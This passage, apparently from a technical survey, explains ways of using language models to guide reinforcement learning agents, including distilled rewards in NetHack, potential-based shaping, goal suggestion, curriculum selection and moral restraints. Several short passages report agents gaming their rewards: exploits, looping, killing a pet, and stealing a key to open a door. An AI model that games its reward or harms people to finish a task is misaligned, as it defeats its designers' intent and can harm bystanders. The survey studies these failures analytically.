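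After training, a small model using TreeFlex answered 48.8% of difficult research questions, compared with 41.5% for an agent that kept its whole history in one long context. On software repair tasks, another small model solved 54.9%, compared with 43.3% for an agent that condenses its history as it goes. Neither of the other agents searched a scored tree, so these results are better evidence for saving states and returning to them than for dropping the scores. The objection to isolated scores still seems right, but a designer who keeps the scores could partly address it by including the agent's discoveries in the prompt and scoring old states again.

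### Actions the agent can't undo

Tree search usually assumes that the agent can return to an earlier state. A program can restore an earlier conversation by copying the text, and TreeFlex restores a saved copy of the software project. But an agent can't undo sending an email or breaking a window, so it can't try these actions to see how good they are without committing to them.

Alternatively, the agent can predict the result of an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text world models, which take a description of a state and an action and describe what would happen next. In simple text games, trained models predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time. If errors are independent, all the predictions in a ten-step sequence will be right about 90% of the time, but in a fifty-step sequence only about 61% of the time. Those models had also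 trained on many examples from such games. In a new building, the predictions are likely to be worst where the agent most needs them, such as for a door whose alarm differs from every alarm the model has read about.

Whether an action can be undone also affects which action is best. Suppose an agent can force a lock, which works 85% of the time. Opening the door has a utility of 10, but forcing the lock may jam it permanently, which has a utility of −40. Forcing it therefore has an expected utility of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 40 = 2.5$. The agent could instead try an old key, which has a 50% chance of working and takes time that lowers utility by 1. If the key fails, the agent can still force the lock, so trying the key first has an expected utility of $-1 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2.5 = 5.25$. If the language model rates both actions equally useful, SayCan's rule forces the lock,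 because 0.85 is higher than 0.5. An agent that looks two steps ahead tries the key first, because it can force the lock after the key fails but can't use the key after the lock jams.

The value of asking a person changes too. Suppose there is no key, and the caretaker knows whether the lock will jam. With his answer, the agent forces the lock only when it will work, which is worth 8.5 on average, so asking adds 6. If a failed attempt did no damage, the agent would lose nothing by trying, and asking would add 0. An agent should therefore be much more willing to ask before a step it can't undo, even when it is 85% sure.

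All of this requires the agent to recognise that the step is permanent, and a language model could miss that in an unfamiliar environment. For the worst cases, a designer can rule out actions before the agent scores them. Wei and colleagues describe agents whose actions must satisfy formal rules, which remove forbidden branches from the search with little computation, regardless of their estimated value. The rules protect only against dangers that someone anticipated, so an agent in an open-ended environment still needs cautious estimates to guard against the others.

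## Training an agent on rewards drawn from a language model

An agent on a shopping site takes only a few dozen actions, so it can query a language model about each one, but training an agent by reinforcement learning takes too many steps for that. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack for two billion steps, which took about 20 hours. During training, a small language model running on its own graphics processor labelled about 810,000 game messages, or 0.04% of the steps. Labelling every step at that rate would have taken about five and a half years.

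Distillation means training a smaller network, called the reward model, on a sample of the language model's answers. The reward model can score every step with very little computation, including steps in situations outside that sample. The agent then trains on these scores as an intrinsic reward, either alone or added to the environment's reward.

### How Motif builds its reward

To win NetHack, a player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, find an amulet and carry it back out. Each game has a new dungeon, and death is permanent. The game shows a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of screens. Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions in Motif, so their language model never had to interpret the map.

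They built the reward in three stages:

1. They saved games played by an existing agent at every stage of its training on the game score. This gave them about ten million observations, from which they drew 500,000 pairs.
2. They asked Llama 2 70B to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse the two messages in a pair, and choose the better one or neither. The default prompt hinted that killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs are good.
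3. They trained a small network to give each message a score $r$ that reproduces the choices.

The third stage uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the network supplying the utilities. The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,y \log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)\,\right]$$

Here $P$ is the formula's probability that message 1 beats message 2, and $y$ is 1 if the language model chose message 1, 0 if it chose message 2, and ½ if it chose neither. Suppose the language model prefers "You descend the stairs." to "Thump!", and the network scores them 1.0 and 0.5. Then $P$ is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Widening the gap between the scores to 2 raises $P$ to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13, so training pushes these two scores apart.

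Most of the highest-scoring messages were sensible, reporting opened doors, hidden passages, stairs and dead monsters. But "It's a wall." was also among them, and longer messages tended to score higher.

Klissarov and colleagues processed the scores further before using them. After rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they computed the reward as

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} r / N^{3} & \text{if } r \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

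where $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. They set the threshold $\epsilon$ at the median, so the lower-scoring half of the messages earns nothing. This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes any penalty for bad events such as kicking the agent's kitten.

Dividing a message's score by $N^3$, where $N$ is the number of times it has appeared, leaves little reward for repetition. A message with a score of 1.6 earns 1.6 the first time, 0.2 the second time and 0.06 the third. Even endless repetition would bring the total to only about 20% more than the first reward. Without the division, the agent got stuck in loops. The language model had scored armour and weapons highly, as a good player would, so the agent kept pursuing them even though it had no action for using them.

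### What Motif's agents learned

An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Training on both rewards worked even better. The agent trained on the score rushed downstairs, because new levels bring quick points, and met monsters it couldn't fight. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained experience and lived longer. The agent trained on the score, which earns points for killing its pet, did so in 99% of games, compared with 33% for Motif's agent.

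The benefit was clearest when rewards were rare. In two tasks, the environment rewarded the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward never succeeded, even with an added bonus for novelty, while Motif's agents made substantial progress. In the hardest task, finding a character called the Oracle, Motif's agents succeeded about 30% of the time, though largely through an exploit described in a later section. In the easiest task, reaching the second level, the novelty bonus led to a higher final success rate than Motif.

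Motif's agent achieved an impressive score without training on it, but the method still used the score indirectly. The saved games came from an agent trained on the score, and the default prompt mentioned it. Performance dropped when all hints were removed from the prompt but was still good, so Llama 2 evidently contained a fair amount of knowledge about what matters in NetHack.

In one task, the agent's success rate also rose with the size of the Llama 2 model, from 7 billion parameters to 13 billion and 70 billion. Zheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 and found no clear difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions on two tasks. Perhaps a model needs only enough knowledge to recognise good events in the early game, and the smaller Llama 3.1 model already has it.

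Klissarov and colleagues also steered the agent by changing the prompt. They told the language model to favour one kind of behaviour and reject others, then compared the resulting agents with one trained using a prompt without hints.

| Behaviour favoured in the prompt | Change in the matching measure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting gold | +106% gold | 64% to 157% |
| Going down the dungeon | +17% descents | 9% to 26% |
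| Fighting | +150% kills | 140% to 161% |

The effect on descents may be smaller because a message reports gold or a kill as soon as it happens, while reaching the next staircase takes a long stretch of exploration and survival. The prompt for fighting also worked too literally, since it raised the score of the message for confirming an attack on the pet dog. An agent can therefore follow a one-sentence instruction quite closely, including in ways its designer didn't intend.

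### Gathering labels during training

Motif needs a varied collection of observations before training starts. In a new environment, an agent with no useful reward may never get far enough to collect them. Collecting Motif's observations took an extra billion steps of play by an agent that already had a reward.

Zheng and colleagues' system, ONI, gathers the labels while the agent trains. The agent sends new messages to a language model on a separate machine and keeps playing without waiting for the labels. The system updates the reward as they arrive. Training runs at 80% to 95% of its original speed.

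The experiments tested three kinds of reward. The simplest stores a label of "helpful" or "unhelpful" for each message and gives a reward of 1 for helpful messages and 0 for everything else, including messages with no label yet. The second trains a network to predict the labels, so it can also reward new messages. The third fits a ranking to pairwise choices, as Motif does.

The version with predicted labels matched Motif on three of four tasks, and did well on the Oracle task, though not as well as Motif. When both methods trained without any environment reward, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. It did this without the extra billion steps. Ranking brought no clear advantage, although a simple label can't distinguish a few gold coins from a few hundred. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the tasks cover too little of the game for such distinctions to matter.

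Keeping only one label in a hundred badly hurt the version that looks up stored labels, but the network that predicts labels did about as well as before. The sample had to reflect how often the agent saw each message. When the researchers stored each distinct message only once, the ranking version failed to learn. They suggest that the network had too few comparisons involving the blank message to score it reliably, because that message had become one of about 70,000 equally likely ones. The agent sees the blank message constantly, so a small error in its score affects a large share of the agent's steps.

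A simpler baseline makes it less clear how much the language model contributed. Zheng and colleagues rewarded an agent for messages whose words resembled those in a description of the goal, using ready-made word vectors instead of a language model. The agent came close to Motif and ONI when its reward used the same division by $N^3$, but failed completely on all three tasks tested without it. Motif had beaten a control that rewarded every message equally, so the content of the messages does matter, but crude word matching captures much of the useful content in the early game.

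Word matching failed when the researchers gave it two opposite goals, "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". Because the two descriptions contain nearly the same words, the two agents behaved almost identically. ONI's agents each followed the goal they were given. A language model therefore seems to matter most when the goal is more complicated than a list of good things.

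### Adding an estimate without changing the best policy

Motif and ONI add their reward directly to the environment's reward, which can change what the best policy is. Potential-based shaping avoids this. It comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, and rewards changes in an estimate instead of the estimate itself. If $\Phi(s)$ is the estimated value of state $s$, the added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

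$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, because the agent gains $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ on entering a state and loses the same amount on leaving it. The final term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, is 0 when an episode ends, because the designer sets $\Phi$ to 0 for any state that ends the episode. If the episode never ends, this term shrinks to 0 as long as $\Phi$ is bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't affect it. The same argument applies from any later state, so shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in state $s$ by the same $\Phi(s)$ and doesn't change which action is best.

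An example environment has three states: a corridor, a lamp room and an open door. The agent starts in the corridor with the key. It can open the door, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or walk into the lamp room, from which it can only return to the corridor. The discount factor is 0.9. The language model wrongly rates the lamp room (0.9) above the corridor (0.2), and it rates the open door at 1. For shaping, $\Phi$ is 0 at the open door because the episode ends there.

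Entering the lamp room gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.61$, and returning to the corridor gives $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.9 = -0.72$. Opening the door gives a total reward of $1 + 0 - 0.2 = 0.80$. The table compares these rewards with giving the agent each state's rating as it enters.

| Policy | Environment's reward only | With potential-based shaping | With ratings added directly |
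|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door at once | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Visit the lamp room once, then open the door | 0.81 | 0.61 | 2.70 |
| Walk back and forth forever | 0.00 | −0.20 | 5.68 |

Shaping lowers every return by 0.2, the rating of the corridor, so opening the door immediately is still best. When the ratings are added directly to the reward, the agent does best by never opening the door.

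Better ratings wouldn't fix this, because a value already counts future rewards, and giving it as a reward at every step counts them repeatedly. The true values of the corridor and the lamp room are 1 and 0.9. If the agent received those numbers on every visit, walking back and forth would earn 9.47, while opening the door would still earn 2.

Dividing by $N^3$, as Motif does, solves part of the problem. In this example, it cuts the return from walking back and forth to 1.23, less than the return from opening the door at once. But visiting the lamp room once and then opening the door still earns 2.70, so the agent would take the detour.

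A good $\Phi$ can also make learning much faster. With the true values as $\Phi$, opening the door gives an immediate total reward of 0 and entering the lamp room gives −0.19, so the agent can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. Motif's scores suit this use quite well because they reward opening a door for what may lie behind it, which Klissarov and colleagues note makes their reward resemble a value function.

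The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a bad $\Phi$ can still mislead the agent for a long time. An agent that stops training early may do worse than it would have without shaping. If $\Phi$ changes during training, as ONI's labels do, the shaping terms still cancel as long as the agent subtracts the same number on leaving a state that it received on entering.

Shaping also needs an environment reward. Without one, every policy has the same return, so shaping could not have produced the result Motif got from its intrinsic reward alone. It also cannot correct an environment reward that encourages harm. Shaping suits progress estimates, but designers often want a merit estimate to change which policy is best, and then they have to use it differently.

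### Using the language model as a regulariser

A designer can also use the language model's action probabilities to influence how the agent learns values. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) do this in *How Can LLM Guide RL?* by penalising policies that differ from the language model's. The value of a state becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \left\{ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{LLM}}) \right\}$$

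where $\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the language model would choose action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)}$, which is 0 when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. Solving for the best policy gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

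The agent therefore starts with the language model's habits and departs from them where its own experience shows a large enough difference in value.

Suppose the language model would enter the lamp room 90% of the time and open the door 10%. The true Q-values are 0.81 for entering the lamp room and 1 for opening the door. If we keep these values fixed, the agent opens the door 12% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 43% with $\lambda = 0.1$, 83% with $\lambda = 0.05$ and 99.9% with $\lambda = 0.02$.

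Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty changes the best policy, but the agent gives up a return of at most $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the truly best policy and the language model's, summed over the steps. In this example the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.3$, so with $\lambda = 0.05$ the loss is at most 0.115. With a small enough $\lambda$, the agent can recover from poor advice, which is the advantage Zhang and colleagues claim over letting the language model act. The loss has no such limit if the language model gives the best action a probability of zero, because the agent will then never take it.

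The full algorithm also keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each action, and sometimes tries the action where the two differ most. The closer the language model's policy is to the best one, the less data the algorithm needs. The experiments used a simpler version that searches several steps ahead and adds the language model's probabilities to an estimated value. With GPT-3, this version completed 97.0% of 134 simulated household tasks, compared with 92.5% for Reflexion, a method in which the model learns from written comments on its failures.

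The gap of six tasks is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The simpler version doesn't use the KL penalty, and its values on the household tasks came from code that the language model wrote and a person checked. This code counted how many of a task's conditions were met. The gap could easily be due to the code or to the search.

### Later ways of drawing rewards from a model

One line of work applies Motif's procedure to skills, which are policies for parts of a task, such as exploring a level. As the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains, a designer describes each behaviour, has a language model compare observations using the description, and distils a separate reward for each skill.

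Other researchers have the model write the reward as code, which also avoids querying it at every step. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the model writes a Python function from a description of the environment. The agent trains on it briefly, its training is checked automatically for signs of failure, and the model revises the function up to three times. Zheng and colleagues point out that such code needs clearly defined variables as input and doesn't work well with free text such as NetHack's messages.

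*RetroAgent* (2026) scores whole attempts instead of individual states. After each attempt, it estimates how much progress the agent made and rewards only the improvement over the best earlier level for that task. If that level is 0.4, a failed attempt with a score of 0.6 earns 0.2. Once the level has risen to 0.6, the same attempt earns nothing. The agent can therefore learn from failures without being rewarded repeatedly for the same partial success. However, inflated scores permanently raise the level that later attempts must beat. If they raise it to 0.9, real progress below that level earns nothing.

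All these methods give the agent something extra to pursue, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that the agent may learn to exploit each added component.

### How language model agents play NetHack now

The strongest recent results come from language models that play NetHack themselves. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 game turns. This is apparently the first recorded win by a language model agent. The model wrote its own software to read the screen, handle routine actions and keep notes, and it could consult the game's source code.

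The software around the model made a large difference. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) reports results on a standard benchmark that scores an agent's progress by how often human players who reached the same point went on to win. GPT-6 Astra's best published game scored 20.6%, with no tools and access to only the last 16 observations. An older model, GPT-5.6, scored 25.7% in a single game when it could use code to search a complete log of its play. When it kept the log while playing the same dungeon up to five times, its best game scored 40.8%.

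Agents also make more progress when they can choose ready-made skills instead of single moves. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, gave 14 models a library of 78 programs for tasks such as exploring and fighting. This raised average progress on the same benchmark scale from 0.7% to 2.0% and cut the average cost of a game from \$4.35 to \$0.59. They also trained two small language models on the change in game score. With the skills, the models' average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large as with single moves. Skills make the reward easier to learn from because one decision can cover many moves, which leaves fewer decisions to credit for each point.

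In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the victories by AI agents and hand-written bots as close calls that relied on lucky dungeons and easier characters. Their company's search software finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons, but it does so by exploring many possible games, which is different from surviving a single one.

The pattern is similar in other games. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 completed the game in just over 27 hours, writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. They used no distilled reward, and sometimes agents don't need a language model either. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026), a small network trained from scratch reached 71% of the maximum return in Craftax, a game of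 crafting and dungeon exploration. It trained for 20 billion steps, ten times as many as ONI's agents.

Rewards distilled from a language model are no longer the most successful way to use one in NetHack, although nobody has compared the approaches on an equal budget. Their remaining advantage is that the finished agent doesn't need the language model. Motif's training software processes about 20,000 frames a second on one graphics processor, far faster than a large model can choose moves. Running without the model matters for a robot that has to react within milliseconds, or for any agent whose actions are hard to express in words.

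## Choosing goals when the environment sets none

NetHack keeps a score, but many open-ended environments have no score and no list of tasks, so the agent also has to decide what to practise. A reward based on pairwise preferences, such as Motif's, scores events after they happen. A language model can instead suggest goals in advance, or judge which of many possible tasks are worth attempting.

Earlier methods mostly rewarded agents for novelty, such as reaching states they had rarely visited or couldn't predict. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) object in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that an environment can contain unlimited useless novelty. Static on a television screen is always unpredictable, and a household robot could try new arrangements of the furniture forever.

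Another common signal is learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate at a task. It steers the agent away from tasks it has mastered and from tasks far beyond its abilities. But *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent could make endless progress at rearranging cutlery in slightly different ways. Learning progress therefore gives the agent no reason to move on to cooking.

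### Rewarding sensible goals

Du and colleagues' method, ELLM, gets its goals from a language model:

1. A program describes in words what the agent can see and what state it is in.
2. The language model reads this description and a list of possible verbs, and suggests several goals, such as chopping down a tree.
3. The system removes any goals the agent has already achieved in the current episode.
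4. After each action, a program writes a caption of what changed.
5. The agent receives a reward if the caption is close enough in meaning to one of the goals.

To measure closeness, a small language model $E$ turns the caption $c$ and each goal $g_i$ into vectors, and the system computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \max_i \cos\big(E(c), E(g_i)\big)$$

The agent receives $r$ if it exceeds a threshold, and nothing otherwise.

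Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, and gave the agent no reward from the game. The agent unlocked about six achievements per episode, while agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three. An agent rewarded for goals from a hand-written list of sensible ones unlocked about nine. The researchers had added many useless actions to the game, such as eating a zombie, so common sense could rule out more actions than in the original.

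They then checked the quality of the goals:

| Type of goal | Share of suggested goals | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the current situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

Infeasible goals did little harm here, because an agent gets no reward for a goal it can't achieve. Senseless goals were a bigger problem, since they accounted for about a third of the rewarded goals. Missing goals may be worse still. The language model's suggestions never included making a wood pickaxe, which a Crafter player needs to mine stone, and more training on the same suggestions would not add that goal.

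In a second test, a simulated robot tidied rooms, and the language model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each object belonged in each place. It rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones, depending on the room. The robot did much better in the two rooms where the model accepted the largest share of the right places.

*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2025) describes DLLM, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and practises on sequences of events that the model predicts. The agent receives a reward when a predicted event matches a goal suggested by a language model, but only once per goal in each sequence. The reward shrinks as the goal becomes familiar, because a constant reward would encourage the agent to keep repeating skills it already has.

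After five million steps in Crafter, DLLM with GPT-4 had an average reward of 15.4, compared with 6.0 for ELLM and 14.3 for human experts. The experts still did better on Crafter's own score, which is based on success rates across all the achievements (50.5 to 38.1). In a Minecraft task with 12 milestones leading to a diamond, DLLM averaged 10.0, the best agent without language averaged 9.1, and ELLM averaged 0.3. DLLM also trains on the environment's own reward, so its results show that suggested goals help when rewards are rare, but not that they can replace rewards altogether.

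### Filtering learnable tasks by interest

OMNI starts from a set of tasks and uses a language model to choose which ones the agent should spend time on. The model provides an interestingness estimate, a value estimate of how worthwhile and novel a task would be for this agent. This differs from a progress estimate, which requires a goal, and from a merit estimate, which doesn't depend on what the agent can already do.

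The system first measures learning progress by keeping two running averages of the agent's success rate at each task, one of which reacts more slowly. The gap between them shows how fast performance is changing. The system counts declines as well as improvements, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. The language model then reads a list of tasks the agent does well and labels the others interesting or boring. If $\ell_i$ is the learning progress on task $i$, the probability of practising it is roughly

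$$p_i = \frac{\ell_i\, m_i}{\sum_j \ell_j\, m_j}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

Suppose an agent in the building with the locked door has four candidate tasks:

| Task | Learning progress | Label | Probability, learning progress only | Probability with OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 0.20 | Interesting | 36.4% | 79.9% |
| Carry the key to the door | 0.05 | Interesting | 9.1% | 20.0% |
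| Walk around the lamp three times | 0.30 | Boring | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| Unlock the door | 0.00 | Interesting | 0% | 0% |

The agent spends more than half its time circling the lamp without the labels, and almost none with them. But the filter is very sensitive to mistakes. If the language model labels picking up the key as boring, that task's probability falls to 0.4%, and the agent spends 99% of its time trying to carry a key it hasn't learned to pick up. The agent doesn't practice unlocking the door either way, because it has made no progress on that task yet.

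Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, in a grid world with 1,364 types of instruction, and in a simulated kitchen. In Crafter, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, or at least 60% in the kitchen.

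| Test | Random choice | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Grid world | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agent learned more tasks in Crafter even though it mostly ignored the boring ones, which suggests that the interesting tasks taught it skills the others needed. Its language model filter also worked nearly as well as one that always gave the intended labels. But the boring tasks were interesting ones with numbers added, as in "collect 5 wood". The Crafter result is therefore good evidence that a language model can recognise repetition, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which new skills are worth having.

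The kitchen had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The researchers tested each agent only on tasks from its own training. OMNI's agent therefore faced tasks GPT-4 had chosen as learnable, while the other two faced random ones that were often too hard.

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from the same year, had a similar automatic curriculum. A language model proposed each new task based on the agent's situation and its earlier successes and failures. The model also wrote programs to carry out the tasks, whereas OMNI's agents learned their actions by reinforcement learning.

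### Writing new tasks and grading them

A fixed environment eventually runs out of interesting things to do, so *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write new environments as code for a physics simulator. The system keeps an archive of tasks the agent has learned and tasks it has failed. It shows a language model a few similar tasks from the archive and prompts it for a new one that is learnable and interesting. The model then writes the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. In a second query, a language model compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive, and the system discards it if it adds nothing new. If the agent fails a task, the model can make it easier, up to a fixed number of attempts.

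In one run, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed six. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. Removing either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks made the generated tasks significantly less diverse.

Faldor and colleagues also counted how many tasks were learnable, solved and interesting, and OMNI-EPIC did best on this count too. But a language model labelled which tasks were interesting, so a version without the instruction to generate interesting tasks was bound to be at a disadvantage. Language models also wrote the tests of success. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with those tests only 72.7% of the time. If the same model sets a goal, checks whether the agent has reached it and rates whether it was worthwhile, a misunderstanding can affect all three steps without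 being noticed. The model may also be biased towards its own work.

Measuring success on something the language model didn't choose is safer. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) does this with DiCode, a system in which a language model writes variations of the game Craftax, such as a world where the agent starts with better equipment. The model receives the agent's success rates and builds on levels the agent already completes at least half the time. The researchers then evaluated the agent on the ordinary game, where its average return was 17% higher than that of the strongest alternative. It also won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods always lost.

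DiCode also needed a way to identify infeasible goals. Craftax rewards easy actions like eating, and without another incentive the agent collected those rewards and ignored the level's goal. The language model then couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one the agent hadn't tried. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected return in the ordinary game.

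When the possible actions are known, a designer can prevent many infeasible goals by restricting the language model to a list of valid instructions. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this option. It is harder to use in an unfamiliar environment, where nobody has a complete list.

### Useful steps that look boring

Common sense can make a task look more useful than it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent in grid worlds that contained a key. The agent reliably fetched the key when a locked door blocked its way, but the key also influenced its behaviour when there was no door. An agent that takes its goals from such a model might waste some time on useless keys.

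Underrating a task can cost more, because the agent may never learn something it needs. Collecting 32 pieces of wood is dull if the agent can already collect 16, and OMNI's Crafter experiments treated such tasks as boring. But it is good preparation for collecting 64. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, replaced the question of whether a task is interesting with the question of what it would help the agent learn next. Apart from some rescaling, the priority of a task is

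$$S(m) = \ell(m)\,\big[w(m) + \alpha D(m)\big]$$

where $\ell(m)$ is learning progress, $w(m)$ is the importance of the task itself, and $D(m)$ is the language model's estimate of how much learning it would help with other unsolved tasks. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much those later benefits count.

Suppose only unlocking the door matters, so picking up the key and circling the lamp both have an importance of 0. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the model estimates $D$ at 0.8 for the key and 0 for the lamp, the key's priority is $0.20 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and the lamp's is 0. The agent practises picking up the key because that can lead to unlocking the door.

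The door still has a priority of 0 until the agent makes some progress on it. For such tasks, the language model names the skills that would show the agent is ready and gives each a weight. If it gives picking up the key a weight of 40% and carrying it to the door 60%, and the agent succeeds at these 80% and 50% of the time, the feasibility of practising the door is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.62$. The system chooses 10% of its practice tasks using feasibility and another 10% at random. It queries the language model only before training, then updates the priorities using the agent's measured success rates.

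Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in Craftax. After training, the agent placed a furnace 79% of the time, compared with 0% using learning progress alone. It reached the dungeon 44% of the time, compared with 2%, and collected 64 pieces of wood 17% of the time, compared with 0%. In its best run, the agent first practised collecting smaller amounts of wood.

These comparisons put the simpler method at a disadvantage because it can only change how often the agent practises the target and treats the other 255 goals as equally worth practising. When all 256 goals counted equally, an agent limited to basic actions learned a little faster with the language model's estimates but ended up performing about the same as without them. An agent that could reuse learned skills as subroutines still did better with the estimates, with an average success rate of 31.3% compared with 25.5% without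 them.

An agent can also learn these judgements from experience. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language model agent to predict its own learning progress, including on goals it has never tried. In its test environment, the agent mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed unless they had extensive expert knowledge. These predictions don't depend on what people find interesting, but they aren't useful until the agent has some experience.

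### Sameness

OMNI assumes that language models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models choose goals as people do. In the study's game, players repeatedly chose one of six potions to brew and tried to work out its recipe. The study compared 50 runs of each model with the results of 175 people.

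People tended to explore, learn several recipes and then practise them in turn. Most of the models were more likely than people to keep choosing the same potion, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B preferred the easier recipes. When free to choose their own goals, GPT-5 and Qwen3 brewed more potions correctly than people did, but they did worse on a surprise test of all the recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behaviour, though its runs varied less than people did. Asking the models to reason first or to act as human participants made little difference overall.

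This suggests that letting a model choose its own goals is risky, but it doesn't directly test OMNI. A model that keeps choosing the same goals for itself may still know which tasks people would find interesting. OMNI also gives the model information about what the agent has already learned and an explicit instruction to favor variety, while the potion game provided neither.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found that agents given no task also settle into three reproducible patterns of behaviour, and that model families differ measurably. Running many copies of one model may therefore produce less variety than a designer expects. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which extends a language model agent to set its own tasks, notes that the implementation and prompt always constrain an agent's goals, however vague the instructions are.

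OMNI-EPIC compares each proposal with an archive, which helps prevent repetition but doesn't add ideas that the model never has. Choosing some tasks at random would eventually select the wood pickaxe task, if someone had put it on the list.

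## Using moral judgements to restrain a reward-seeking agent

An agent rewarded only for opening the door will steal the sleeping caretaker's key if that is the quickest way in. Potential-based shaping can't prevent the theft, because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

A common design gives the agent two parts, one of which learns to pursue the reward as usual. The other estimates the moral merit of each available action, and a formula uses that estimate to make harmful actions less likely. Researchers often call this second part an artificial conscience. Most of the evidence comes from text adventure games, which offer many opportunities for theft and murder and sometimes reward these acts.

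### Penalties and mixtures

The simplest formula subtracts a fixed penalty from the Q-value of any action that looks harmful:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[f(s,a) > \gamma]$$

Here $f$ is the harm score, $\gamma$ is a threshold (not the discount factor), and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The bracketed term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

The alternative is to mix two policies:

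$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

$P_{\text{RL}}$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$, so it favours actions that lead to reward. $P_{\text{attribute}}$ does the same with the negative of the harm classifier's raw score, so it favours the least harmful action. The choice of action depends only on reward at $\alpha = 0$ and only on the harm score at $\alpha = 1$.

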